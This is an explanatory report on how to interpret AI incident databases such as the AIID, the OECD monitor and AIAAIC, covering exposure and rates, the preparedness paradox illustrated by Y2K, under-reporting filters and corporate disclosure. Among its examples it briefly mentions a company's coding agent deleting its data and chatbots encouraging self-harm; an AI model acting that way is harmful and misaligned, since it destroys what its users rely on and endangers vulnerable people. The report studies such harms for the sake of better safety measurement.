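# How to Read AI Incident Databases When Defences Prevent the Incidents They Would Record

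## What do AI incident databases record?

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident database records events in which an AI system played a part in actual or alleged harm. One entry might describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian, and another a court filing that cited cases a chatbot had made up. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators have long pooled records of failures to prevent repeats. The Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the best-known AI incident database, credits improvements of this kind with an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970.

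People created AI incident databases to help prevent incidents. They have since also used them to gauge how dangerous AI is, which is harder to justify. A short list of incidents may mean that the danger is small, that defences work well, or that harm goes unrecorded.

AI incident databases do not share a vocabulary. In this report, an *incident* is an event that implicates an AI system in actual or alleged harm. A *hazard* is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. A *near miss* is an event that would have been an incident but for chance or a late safeguard. Aviation uses "incident" differently. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns somebody.

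### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in late 2020. Sean McGregor started it with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups. According to the database's *Contact and Follow* page, its steward is now the Responsible AI Collaborative.

Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and similar documents through a web form open to anyone, and human editors decide what to do with them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from only 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to send in articles about mishaps that they happen to come across, rather than search for them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most people submit a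 single report, and that the most prolific submitters are current or former AIID editors.

The contents of an incident database depend a good deal on what a fairly small group of people happens to read. For example, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* having worked backwards through Kosovo's local press after seeing reports of AI-made videos around the country's election. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such a cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

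Editors file each document as a "report" and group all the reports on one event under a numbered incident. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, there were 4,743 reports and 962 incidents, with one to 58 reports per incident. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not decide whether an allegation is true.

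The AIID's definition of an incident is wider than the one above and includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, which matters a lot for anyone using the data to learn about defences. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm. If the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor apply similar reasoning to computer security. An attempted attack can qualify if a real target came credibly close to harm and an outside intervention or a failed step prevented it, but editors should not treat every blocked probe as near harm.

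This rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, which would otherwise fill up with trivial entries. It also means that databases record cases where luck averted the harm but normally omit those where a safeguard worked as designed.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in spring 2026. By September, the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697. Entry numbers are only a rough guide to the total, because editors retire some of them when they merge duplicates.

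### The OECD monitor and the AIAAIC repository

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It uses only news articles, although the OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into clusters, each covering one event. The OECD retrieves the clusters that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events based on a summary. The models then process the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among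 the articles replaces the event's first label. For example, if two out of three articles on an "incident" are labelled hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities, the environment, the running of critical infrastructure, or human rights and other legally protected rights. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. A near miss that the AIID would record as an incident therefore counts as a hazard in AIM, if news outlets reported it.

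AIM is the much larger collection. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it in spring 2026. By mid-September, the OECD listing had reached about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined, up from about 14,557 in late April, or about 17 new entries a day.

The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become a public-interest resource, independent of government and industry. Members of the public can propose entries, which staff or volunteers check against a user guide. Its remit is the loosest of the three and extends to algorithms and automation in general. On its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, AIAAIC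 invites reports of demonstrable harm and also of cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, so a controversy can be included without anyone having shown harm.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives over 4,500 reports for AIAAIC and about 5,000 for the AIID. AIAAIC's figure is not comparable with the AIID's 1,460 incidents, because one counts reports and the other counts incidents.

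### Lists of flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a much older catalogue in computer security, looks similar to an AI incident database but serves a different purpose. It assigns an identifier to each publicly disclosed security flaw, so that a software maker and a network administrator in different countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. It held more than 141,000 entries when the AIID launched, and it was one of the models for the AIID, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges.

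A CVE entry describes a weakness. It can exist before any attacker has used the weakness, and it stays on the list after the maker has fixed it. Good defence therefore shortens a list of harms but not a list of flaws. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) illustrates the difference with a news story about researchers who fooled image-recognition software by making small changes to street signs. The AIID did not treat the story as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the trick on a road. It keeps a separate list of "issues" for such cases, roughly what the OECD calls hazards.

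### Counts, exposure and rates

To judge how dangerous a system is from a count of its incidents, readers need some idea of how much people use it. Epidemiologists call the amount of use or contact that gives harm a chance to occur *exposure*. (The "exposures" in CVE's name are unrelated.) A *rate* is the count divided by the exposure.

Suppose delivery robots in one city drive 2 million miles in a year and have 20 collisions, while those in a second city drive 200,000 miles and have 5. The first city has four times as many collisions, but the second city's collision rate is two and a half times as high, at 25 per million miles compared with 10.

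The choice of unit can matter as much as dividing at all. Suppose the first city's robots made a million deliveries over those miles, and the second city's made 400,000 because its trips are short. The first city then has 20 collisions per million deliveries and the second has 12.5, which reverses the ranking. Both rates are correct, but someone who wants to know about robots on a given stretch of pavement should use the rate per mile, while someone choosing how to send a parcel should use the rate per delivery.

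An incident database supplies, at best, the numerator of this fraction. For most kinds of AI harm the denominator is missing because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, companies rarely publish how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. Both are needed because even an exact exposure figure can't correct for incidents missing from the count.

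### Two things that "true risk" can mean

Suppose next that the robots in the first city have an emergency brake that prevents nine out of every ten collisions. The 20 collisions are the ones it did not prevent. The *residual risk*, the harm expected with present defences in place, is 10 collisions per million miles. The *underlying risk*, the harm expected without the defence in question, is 100 per million miles.

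Either number can reasonably be called the true risk, so two people can argue about it for a long time while each means a different one. A pedestrian who wants to know whether the pavement is safe needs the residual figure, while an operator considering removing the brake to save money needs the underlying one.

If half of the collisions that do occur go unreported, the log contains 10, a rate of 5 per million miles. Perfect reporting would raise the rate to 10, which is the residual risk. It would not reveal the underlying risk of 100, because the defence prevented the other 180 collisions. Estimating how many collisions went unreported takes different evidence from estimating how many were prevented, and readers cannot tell from a low count alone which number is larger.

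Underlying risk also has to be defined relative to a particular defence. If the brake is removed but the robots' speed limit stays, the figure is 100 per million miles, and it would presumably be higher if the speed limit were removed too.

### What one entry stands for

All of this assumes that one entry means one harm, and often it does not.

In AIM the usual problem is that one event turns into several entries. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days after it first appears. A separate check merges new entries that match existing ones, but the OECD says articles published after the four days are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of serious harm often lasts longer than that. A death may be reported in the first week, followed by a lawsuit months later and a settlement the year after. Under the AIID's rules, editors attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the original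 incident.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered this difference when they searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and what they call composite narratives (articles about a general pattern or propensity instead of a single event), three individual cases remained.

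The AIID has fewer duplicates, but some of its entries cover a very large number of cases. The same search found 12 matches there for 2025. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composites. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all of these, so the total depends almost entirely on how one reads those two records. One of them was based on OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thinking.

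Incidents on other subjects also vary widely in scale, though each adds one to the total. In Incident 1585, a moderation system at the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. In Incident 1546, an earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. In Incident 1478, scammers used fake pictures of a missing dog to get money from a family in Florida. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The AIID counts the scandal as one incident. Its editors could have counted each family separately, and Paeth and colleagues don't claim that either choice is obviously right.

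Editors sometimes create one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single episode within it. Atherton and McGregor allow this if each record is useful to somebody searching the archive. This is good practice for a library, but it gives statisticians a unit of counting that changes from row to row.

The *Initial Collection Methodology* of the AI Incident Database (AIID) describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, started with links that earlier collectors had assembled, took search terms from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. United States law required the aviation industry to report its incidents, but no comparable law applied to AI, so the collection could contain only events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The page advises users to treat the data as representing "public incidents" rather than all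 the incidents known to have occurred. The OECD likewise expects AIM to hold only a subset of the world's AI incidents and hazards. Atherton and McGregor add that a lack of AIID records for a country or an industry is no evidence that nothing happened there.

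## How does an effective defence make a danger look small?

The delivery robots' emergency brake prevents 180 collisions a year, and none of them appears in the logs. Someone who saw only the logs might decide that the robots hardly need a brake. The mistake of judging a danger small because preparation kept the damage small is called the *preparedness paradox*.

General Omar Bradley used the phrase in a different sense in 1949, when he told a US congressional subcommittee that military planners faced a "preparedness paradox" because a country can bankrupt itself by arming, yet needs an army ready to fight. The phrase came back into use during the Covid-19 pandemic. Where the predicted wave of illness did not arrive, some people concluded that the measures against it had been pointless.

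Some commentators called the preparedness paradox the "prevention paradox", but that name belongs to a different idea. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill and 99,000 people each have a 1% chance. The high-risk group will have about 100 cases and everyone else about 990. This pattern would hold even if nobody took any precautions, whereas the preparedness paradox depends on precautions having prevented cases.

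### Three worlds with the same log

A short equation shows how the mistake arises. Call an *attempt* any attack, misuse or failure that would cause harm if no defence stopped it, and let A be the number of attempts. The *blocked share*, b, is the fraction of attempts that defences stop before harm occurs. The *recorded share*, r, is the fraction of harms that end up in the database. The *logged count*, L, is then

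L = A × (1 − b) × r

For the robots, A is 200 collisions that would happen without the brake, b is 0.9 and r is 0.5, so L is 10. Many other combinations also give 10:

| World | Attempts (A) | Blocked share (b) | Harms that occur | Recorded share (r) | Logged count (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily defended | 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Half defended | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Undefended | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

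If the defences disappeared and nothing else changed, the heavily defended world would suffer 10,000 harms, the half-defended world 200 and the undefended world 20. Someone who reads only the logs cannot tell which world they are in.

This is because the log fixes only the product of the three quantities. For any blocked share below 1 and any recorded share above 0, some number of attempts will give a result of 10. The log therefore shows only that there were at least 10 attempts.

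As with the robots, perfect reporting would reveal only the residual risk, which is 100 harms in both the heavily defended and the half-defended world, although their underlying risks differ by a factor of 50. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that AI incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the risky systems are and what share of incidents people report. To measure the underlying risk, analysts also need to know what share of potential harms the defences blocked.

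Working backwards from the log to the number of attempts also requires knowing very precisely what share the defence blocks. If 100 harms get through a defence that stops 99% of attempts, there were 10,000 attempts, but if it stops 99.9%, there were 100,000. I expect few operators know that share to within a percentage point, so the estimate is least reliable where the defence is most effective.

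People can also make the reverse error and mistake underlying risk for residual risk. Hanania (2026) complains that many alarming AI security incidents resemble crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic braking, and that the public concludes from such tests that cars are inherently unsafe. Testing with the safeguards off is a good way to learn about underlying risk, but it overstates the danger to people who use the product with the safeguards on.

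### Deterred, blocked or contained

The equation assumes that the number of attempts would be the same without the defence. Whether that is true depends on how the defence works. For example, a fraudster might want a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners into giving up their bank details.

The fraudster may have heard that the chatbot refuses such requests and that its maker closes the accounts of people who make them, and so never asks. Such deterrence lowers A itself and leaves almost no trace, because no attempt was made. At best, investigators might notice the same fraudster on a less guarded service. A therefore understates the underlying risk. If the defences in the heavily defended world discourage another 30,000 attempts, removing them would lead to 40,000 harms instead of 10,000.

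If the fraudster does ask and the chatbot refuses, the defence has blocked the attempt, which raises b. Blocking usually leaves a trace on the defender's side. The company may have a record of the refused request, or of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that an AI system reads) caught by a filter. Such records rarely reach the public, and the AIID's rule on built-in safeguards would keep most of them out of the database anyway.

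Suppose instead that the chatbot writes the messages, a pensioner falls for one, and the bank recovers the money within an hour. This is containment. The attempt doesn't count as blocked, because harm has occurred, but the harm is small. Small harms attract fewer journalists and complaints, so containment tends to lower r. It can also push an event below an official reporting threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects advanced AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, so it calls for work on absorbing and recovering from them. If that work succeeds, it will make incident logs look better without preventing any attempts.

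### From a low count to a weaker defence

The paradox matters because people act on low counts. Suppose a budget committee in each world sees 10 incidents and decides that it is spending too much on safety. In the heavily defended world, the cut lowers the blocked share from 99% to 90%, which lets through ten times as many attempts and raises harms from 100 to 1,000. In the undefended world, the committee cancels a planned defence that would have prevented at most 20 harms.

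The correction may come slowly. If attackers take a year to notice the weaker defence, the committee sees a second quiet year and may cut again. When the count rises, the danger seems to have grown, although the number of attempts may not have changed.

The people who run a defence are badly placed to argue against the cut. John Koskinen, who coordinated the United States government's work on the Year 2000 computer bug, told American RadioWorks in *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been for half the world to stop and then somehow start again.

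A version of this loop already appears in proposals for AI policy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how governments might decide when to relax a treaty that restricts the development of advanced AI. One possible signal is that no AI incidents occur while the treaty is in force. The paper calls this weak evidence, mainly because a safe period under restrictions may reveal little about what would happen without them. It adds that someone who wanted to keep the treaty could cause incidents on purpose. I think the first problem is more serious because it arises even when everyone is honest.

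### The Year 2000 bug

The usual test case for the preparedness paradox is the Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. To save scarce memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so in 2000 many programs would read "00" as 1900. They could then miscalculate ages, reject valid expiry dates or stop working, and many unrelated systems could fail at once. Organisations spent years finding and repairing the faulty code, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of this work at $300 billion to $500 billion, but warns that the evidence for this figure is poor.

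Thomas ran Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte and so had a stake in the answer, but the lecture's best evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some engineers set their clocks forward before making repairs, to see what would happen. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in mid-1998, its computers shut down the reactor because they could not recognise the date. At a Chrysler car assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These tests measured the underlying risk directly because the defence was not yet in place.

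Other tests suggested that dangerous faults were rare. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. Kraft still regarded every controller as critical, because an error could leave food undercooked. According to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), experts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2% to 3% of the computer chips built into equipment would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001% would.

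The danger was real, but some people had badly overestimated parts of it. The dispute is over how much of the spending was necessary.

Before 2000, the economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press that fears about the Y2K bug were overblown. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) concludes that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. It recommends that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Its main evidence is a comparison of countries. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe did very little to prepare. Neither Italy nor these Eastern European countries suffered serious disruption.

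The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had helped set up, compared Y2K spending in 50 countries after adjusting for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but the Center found no significant differences in outcome. This is roughly what one would expect if the repairs had been needless.

This is also what we would expect if the low spenders benefited from other people's repairs, and there is good evidence that they did. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that when Italy's coordinator began calling the main utilities, they said they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them, and nobody had told the government. The oil company Shell ran technical training for its suppliers and shared what it knew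 about vulnerable systems. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, published in The Conversation, notes that South Korea, Russia and small businesses similarly received software patches that others had paid to develop.

Late repairs were also far cheaper. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code, and experts expected this to exceed $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few cents. A country could therefore spend little and still repair a lot. Italy's spending was also not negligible. Thomas reproduces estimates of $97 per telephone line in Italy, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Those figures appear to cover only 1999, and American organisations had started years earlier, so the full gap between Italy and the United States was probably wider.

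Quiggin answers some of these objections. Italy had plenty of computers, so a lack of them can't explain why it had so few problems. Countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the Y2K bug was most common in old code. And if countries could rely on others' work, Australia should have done the same and saved much of its estimated A$12 billion.

I find the last reply convincing as advice to Australia but weak as an argument about the world. Any one country could have waited for cheap tools, but if every country had waited, nobody would have built them. We can therefore learn little from the comparison with Italy about what would have happened without any repairs. We can learn something about the value of additional spending by a country that started early and kept going, and on that point Quiggin's case looks fairly good.

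The comparison of organisations has the same ambiguity. Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had heard of almost none. The Council took this as a sign that companies could fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin replies that this is the cheap strategy sceptics had recommended. Both describe containment, and I think Quiggin is right that it was enough for most small firms.

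Quiggin also argues that the best forecast for critical-system failures in 2000 was zero, because nobody had reported any in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems moved into the 2000 financial year. But many organisations had finished a good part of their repairs by then. The lack of reported failures was evidence that further repairs would add little, at least for systems like those that had already moved into the 2000 financial year, but not that the earlier repairs had been unnecessary.

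All of these arguments rely on a poor record of what failed. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Brazil and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's official website, although reliable news services had reported incidents there. Umpleby explains that the American coordination centre set a threshold for "reportable failures" to avoid being swamped, and that engineers fixed things so quickly that few failures met the threshold. In *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten*, a researcher told News On 6 that an unnamed telecommunications company had 100 Y2K errors in the first week of January. Under-reporting, repairs and exaggerated forecasts all helped make the new year seem quiet.

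At least one serious failure went unnoticed at first. In January 2000, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome because of this, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

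Repairs also caused failures. A botched Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Something similar may be happening now, as AI systems find software flaws faster than organisations can patch them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links the rush to install patches to a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere. If this link is right, the outages are widely reported while the attacks that patching prevented go unseen, so an incident log can make a useful defence look as if it does more harm than good.

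The defenders were more confident in their official verdicts than this evidence allows. The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified and the spending necessary. The Cooperation Center credited the repairs with averting a crisis, although it conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". Thomas is more measured and admits that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the danger to some extent. I think doing nothing would have caused serious damage and that much of the later spending achieved little. Both claims can be true, and much of the argument about Y2K comes from treating them as incompatible.

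### Can the paradox excuse any precaution?

This reasoning is flawed because it can never show that a precaution was wasted. People say they should have prepared more if disaster strikes, and credit the preparations if it doesn't. A man who scatters salt to keep wild tigers out of Sweden could cite their absence as evidence that the salt works, even though there would be none there without it.

Quiggin noticed that officials could always attribute a quiet new year to the success of their Y2K work. Their incentives also favoured repairs, since a manager who paid for needless ones faced little criticism, while one who waited and was unlucky could expect a lawsuit. I think this objection is correct but incomplete. The absence of incidents is not evidence that a defence works or that it was needless, but we can use other observations to tell which is true.

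The most direct test is to remove the defence somewhere safe and watch what happens. If the Swedish reactor had kept running with its clock set to 2000, that would have been some evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Investigators can also ask what the defence has stopped. Programmers who repaired Y2K code could show the faults they had found, and a company that found none in thousands of programs would have had good reason to stop looking.

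Places without a defence also help show whether it works. If it does, harm should appear there, as it did in the hospitals whose faulty software nobody had repaired. Unprotected places that do just as well as protected ones are evidence against the defence, but only if they really are unprotected, and Italy did have some protection. *Rankin On Thursday* mentions that The Gambia did have major problems on the night, though one country proves little about the rest.

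Analysts can sometimes measure a hazard separately from the harm it causes. In Turkana, Kenya, the International Rescue Committee spent about $112,000 preparing to give cash to 1,300 households if forecasts of drought or flood crossed a set threshold. The threshold was never met, and the households received nothing (Labeille and Kirby, 2026, *The Price of Preparedness*). The forecasts were independent of the scheme, so nobody could claim that it had averted a disaster. When Portugal closed its schools for Storm Charles in November 2026 and the damage was milder than many had feared, the opposition accused the government of overreacting (Pande, 2026, *The Preparedness Paradox*). Wind measurements could similarly show whether the storm was weaker than forecast. If it was as strong as forecast, the closures become a more plausible explanation for the mild damage.

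For attacks on computer systems, the equivalent is a count of all attempts, successful or not. Defenders can get part of this count from decoy servers. If there are many attempts and few succeed, the defence is probably having some effect. If there are hardly any attempts, either there is little danger or the defence has deterred attackers.

By these standards, the claim that Y2K repairs prevented serious failures could have been refuted, but it wasn't. The claim that all of the spending was necessary was never tested in a comparable way. Quiggin points out that the Australian government's final report on its programme ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs with benefits. Statisticians can estimate a defence's effect, but only with data collected while the defence is running.

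Deterrence is the hardest case, because it leaves no stopped attempts to count, and a test with the safeguard off can't show whether attackers would come back. The best evidence probably comes from unguarded services that offer the same rewards. If criminals ignore those too, fear of the defence probably isn't keeping them away from the guarded one.

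## How many AI incidents never reach a public record?

Some harms that defences fail to prevent never reach a database, so the recorded share, r, is below 1. Nobody has measured r for AI harms as a whole, and any estimate of the missing cases needs strong assumptions. It is easier to see where cases drop out. An event has to pass about six filters before it is added to a public count.

### Six filters

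Suppose an employer's AI screening software wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant because of a gap in her CV.

For an incident to reach a public database, somebody first has to notice the harm (*detection*). A job applicant rejected because of faulty software gets the same polite refusal as hundreds of others, so she may never suspect anything. If she does, somebody has to connect the rejection to the software instead of blaming a careless recruiter (*attribution*). Somebody then has to write the case down (*recording*), but a manager who learns of the fault might just change a setting. The account has to become public (*disclosure*), whether through the employer, the applicant, a court or a journalist. The database's staff or software have to find it (*capture*), which is less likely if it appeared only in a local newspaper. Finally, the event has to meet the database's definition (*scope*).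 Editors of the AIID would leave it out if they thought the employer would probably have rejected her anyway.

The percentages in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | Somebody links it to an AI system | 60% | 300 |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down | 50% | 150 |
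| Disclosure | The account becomes public | 20% | 30 |
| Capture | The database's staff or software find it | 50% | 15 |
| Scope | It meets the database's definition | 80% | 12 |

Each percentage is a share of the cases that reached that stage, so r is their product, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.012. Only 12 of the 1,000 harms enter the database, although five of the six filters let through at least half of what reaches them. If every filter passed 80% of cases, about 26% would get through all six, and if every filter passed 50%, fewer than 2% would.

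Editors control only capture and scope. If they did both perfectly, the database would hold 30 of the 1,000 cases instead of 12. If every recorded case became public and editors changed nothing, it would hold 60.

Real cases don't always pass through the filters in this order. A victim can take a story straight to a newspaper, and a company can have evidence of a fault in its logs for months before anyone realises the fault hurt somebody.

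### Which harms get through

When a robotaxi kills a pedestrian, the police come, the car is still there, and reporters usually arrive the same day. Suppose 95% of such deaths pass each of the attribution, disclosure and capture filters, and all pass the other three. The database would then contain about 86% of them. For the rejected job applicants, suppose the shares passing the six filters are 5%, 30%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 90%, so the database would contain about one case in 3,000. If it held six entries of each kind, the two problems would look equally common, but the entries would represent seven deaths and nearly 18,000 rejections.

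Mengesha and colleagues warn that existing databases, because they depend on news, tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are chronic or spread across many people.

An AI incident is more likely to reach a public record if it has an obvious victim who knows that an AI system was involved. Discrimination by software often shows up only in a comparison of thousands of decisions, which no single applicant can make. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may be too ashamed to tell anyone, or may never learn that the voice was artificial. When a company's own coding agent deletes its data, the company has little reason to tell anyone outside. The same database can therefore be a decent record of one kind of harm and nearly useless for another.

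### Why companies keep quiet

Companies usually know more than anyone else about how their AI systems fail. Sean McGregor started the AIID hoping that companies and governments would pool their incident records there. Eight years later, this has not happened as hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) puts much of the blame on liability.

To win damages from a company, a plaintiff has to establish a harm, and a company's incident report describes a harm and what caused it. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. A frank incident report can therefore become evidence against the company that wrote it, and plaintiffs' lawyers most want the same details that help engineers prevent a repeat.

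The legal risk has been growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor sees the verdict as part of a trend of courts treating software as a product that can be defective.

Companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" or "incident". Even if companies published them, an outsider would find it hard to count the incidents among them, because a bug report need not record whether the bug hurt anyone.

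McGregor advises companies to keep gathering incidents internally and to have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would not add any cases to a public database.

Governments could collect the data instead, as they do for plane crashes and the side effects of medicines. McGregor thinks this is politically difficult because data on harms can increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for the authority to publish its data on dangerous products, and people still contest that authority. Governments have long coordinated data on security flaws, which companies accept because they benefit too, so McGregor suggests that governments start with AI security incidents and work towards other harms later.

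McGregor argues from incentives and does not count the reports that companies decided not to write. Such a count would be hard to get. Liability can also encourage companies to report, since a company that hides a known defect may be in more trouble if the defect comes out. But McGregor's argument fits what companies tell their investors.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies with 9,001 incidents from three incident databases, the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Language models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and the researchers checked samples of the results against a human's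 labels.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event. In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk in either set of filings. In another 845, it disclosed it in both.

Disclosing a type of risk is much easier than reporting an incident. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had named that general kind of harm. Across all 1,901 cases, companies reported the specific incident in only 33 (1.7%).

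The filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

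To check whether this gap could be a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the actual data. The most likely explanation is financial, because a faulty product loses its maker sales and leads to lawsuits, while damage to public debate rarely gives any one person grounds to sue.

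Companies also differ a lot in how often they had disclosed the relevant risk before an incident. Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents, largely because its filings warned about accidents involving driver-assistance features. Amazon had done so for 8 out of 150. Companies that only used an AI system were less likely to have disclosed the risk than companies that supplied one (24% compared with 58%).

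The finding that half of incidents went unmatched depends partly on how finely the risks are divided. The unmatched share is 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as a match. The share has also been falling as companies list more AI risks, from 68% for incidents in 2022 to 26% for those in the first half of 2026.

The 1.7% figure measures how often companies mentioned the sampled incidents in their filings. It can't be used as an estimate of r, because every incident in the sample was already in a public database. Some of the omissions are reasonable, since a misleading image in Google Search is trivial relative to Alphabet's revenue, however much it harms the person it misrepresents. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.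 Still, companies that rarely mention incidents the press has already covered probably say even less about those that no outsider knows of.

### What the law requires companies to report

A few laws now oblige companies to report AI incidents to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
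| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers only | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

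In May 2026, the same researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents, or even encouraged voluntary ones.

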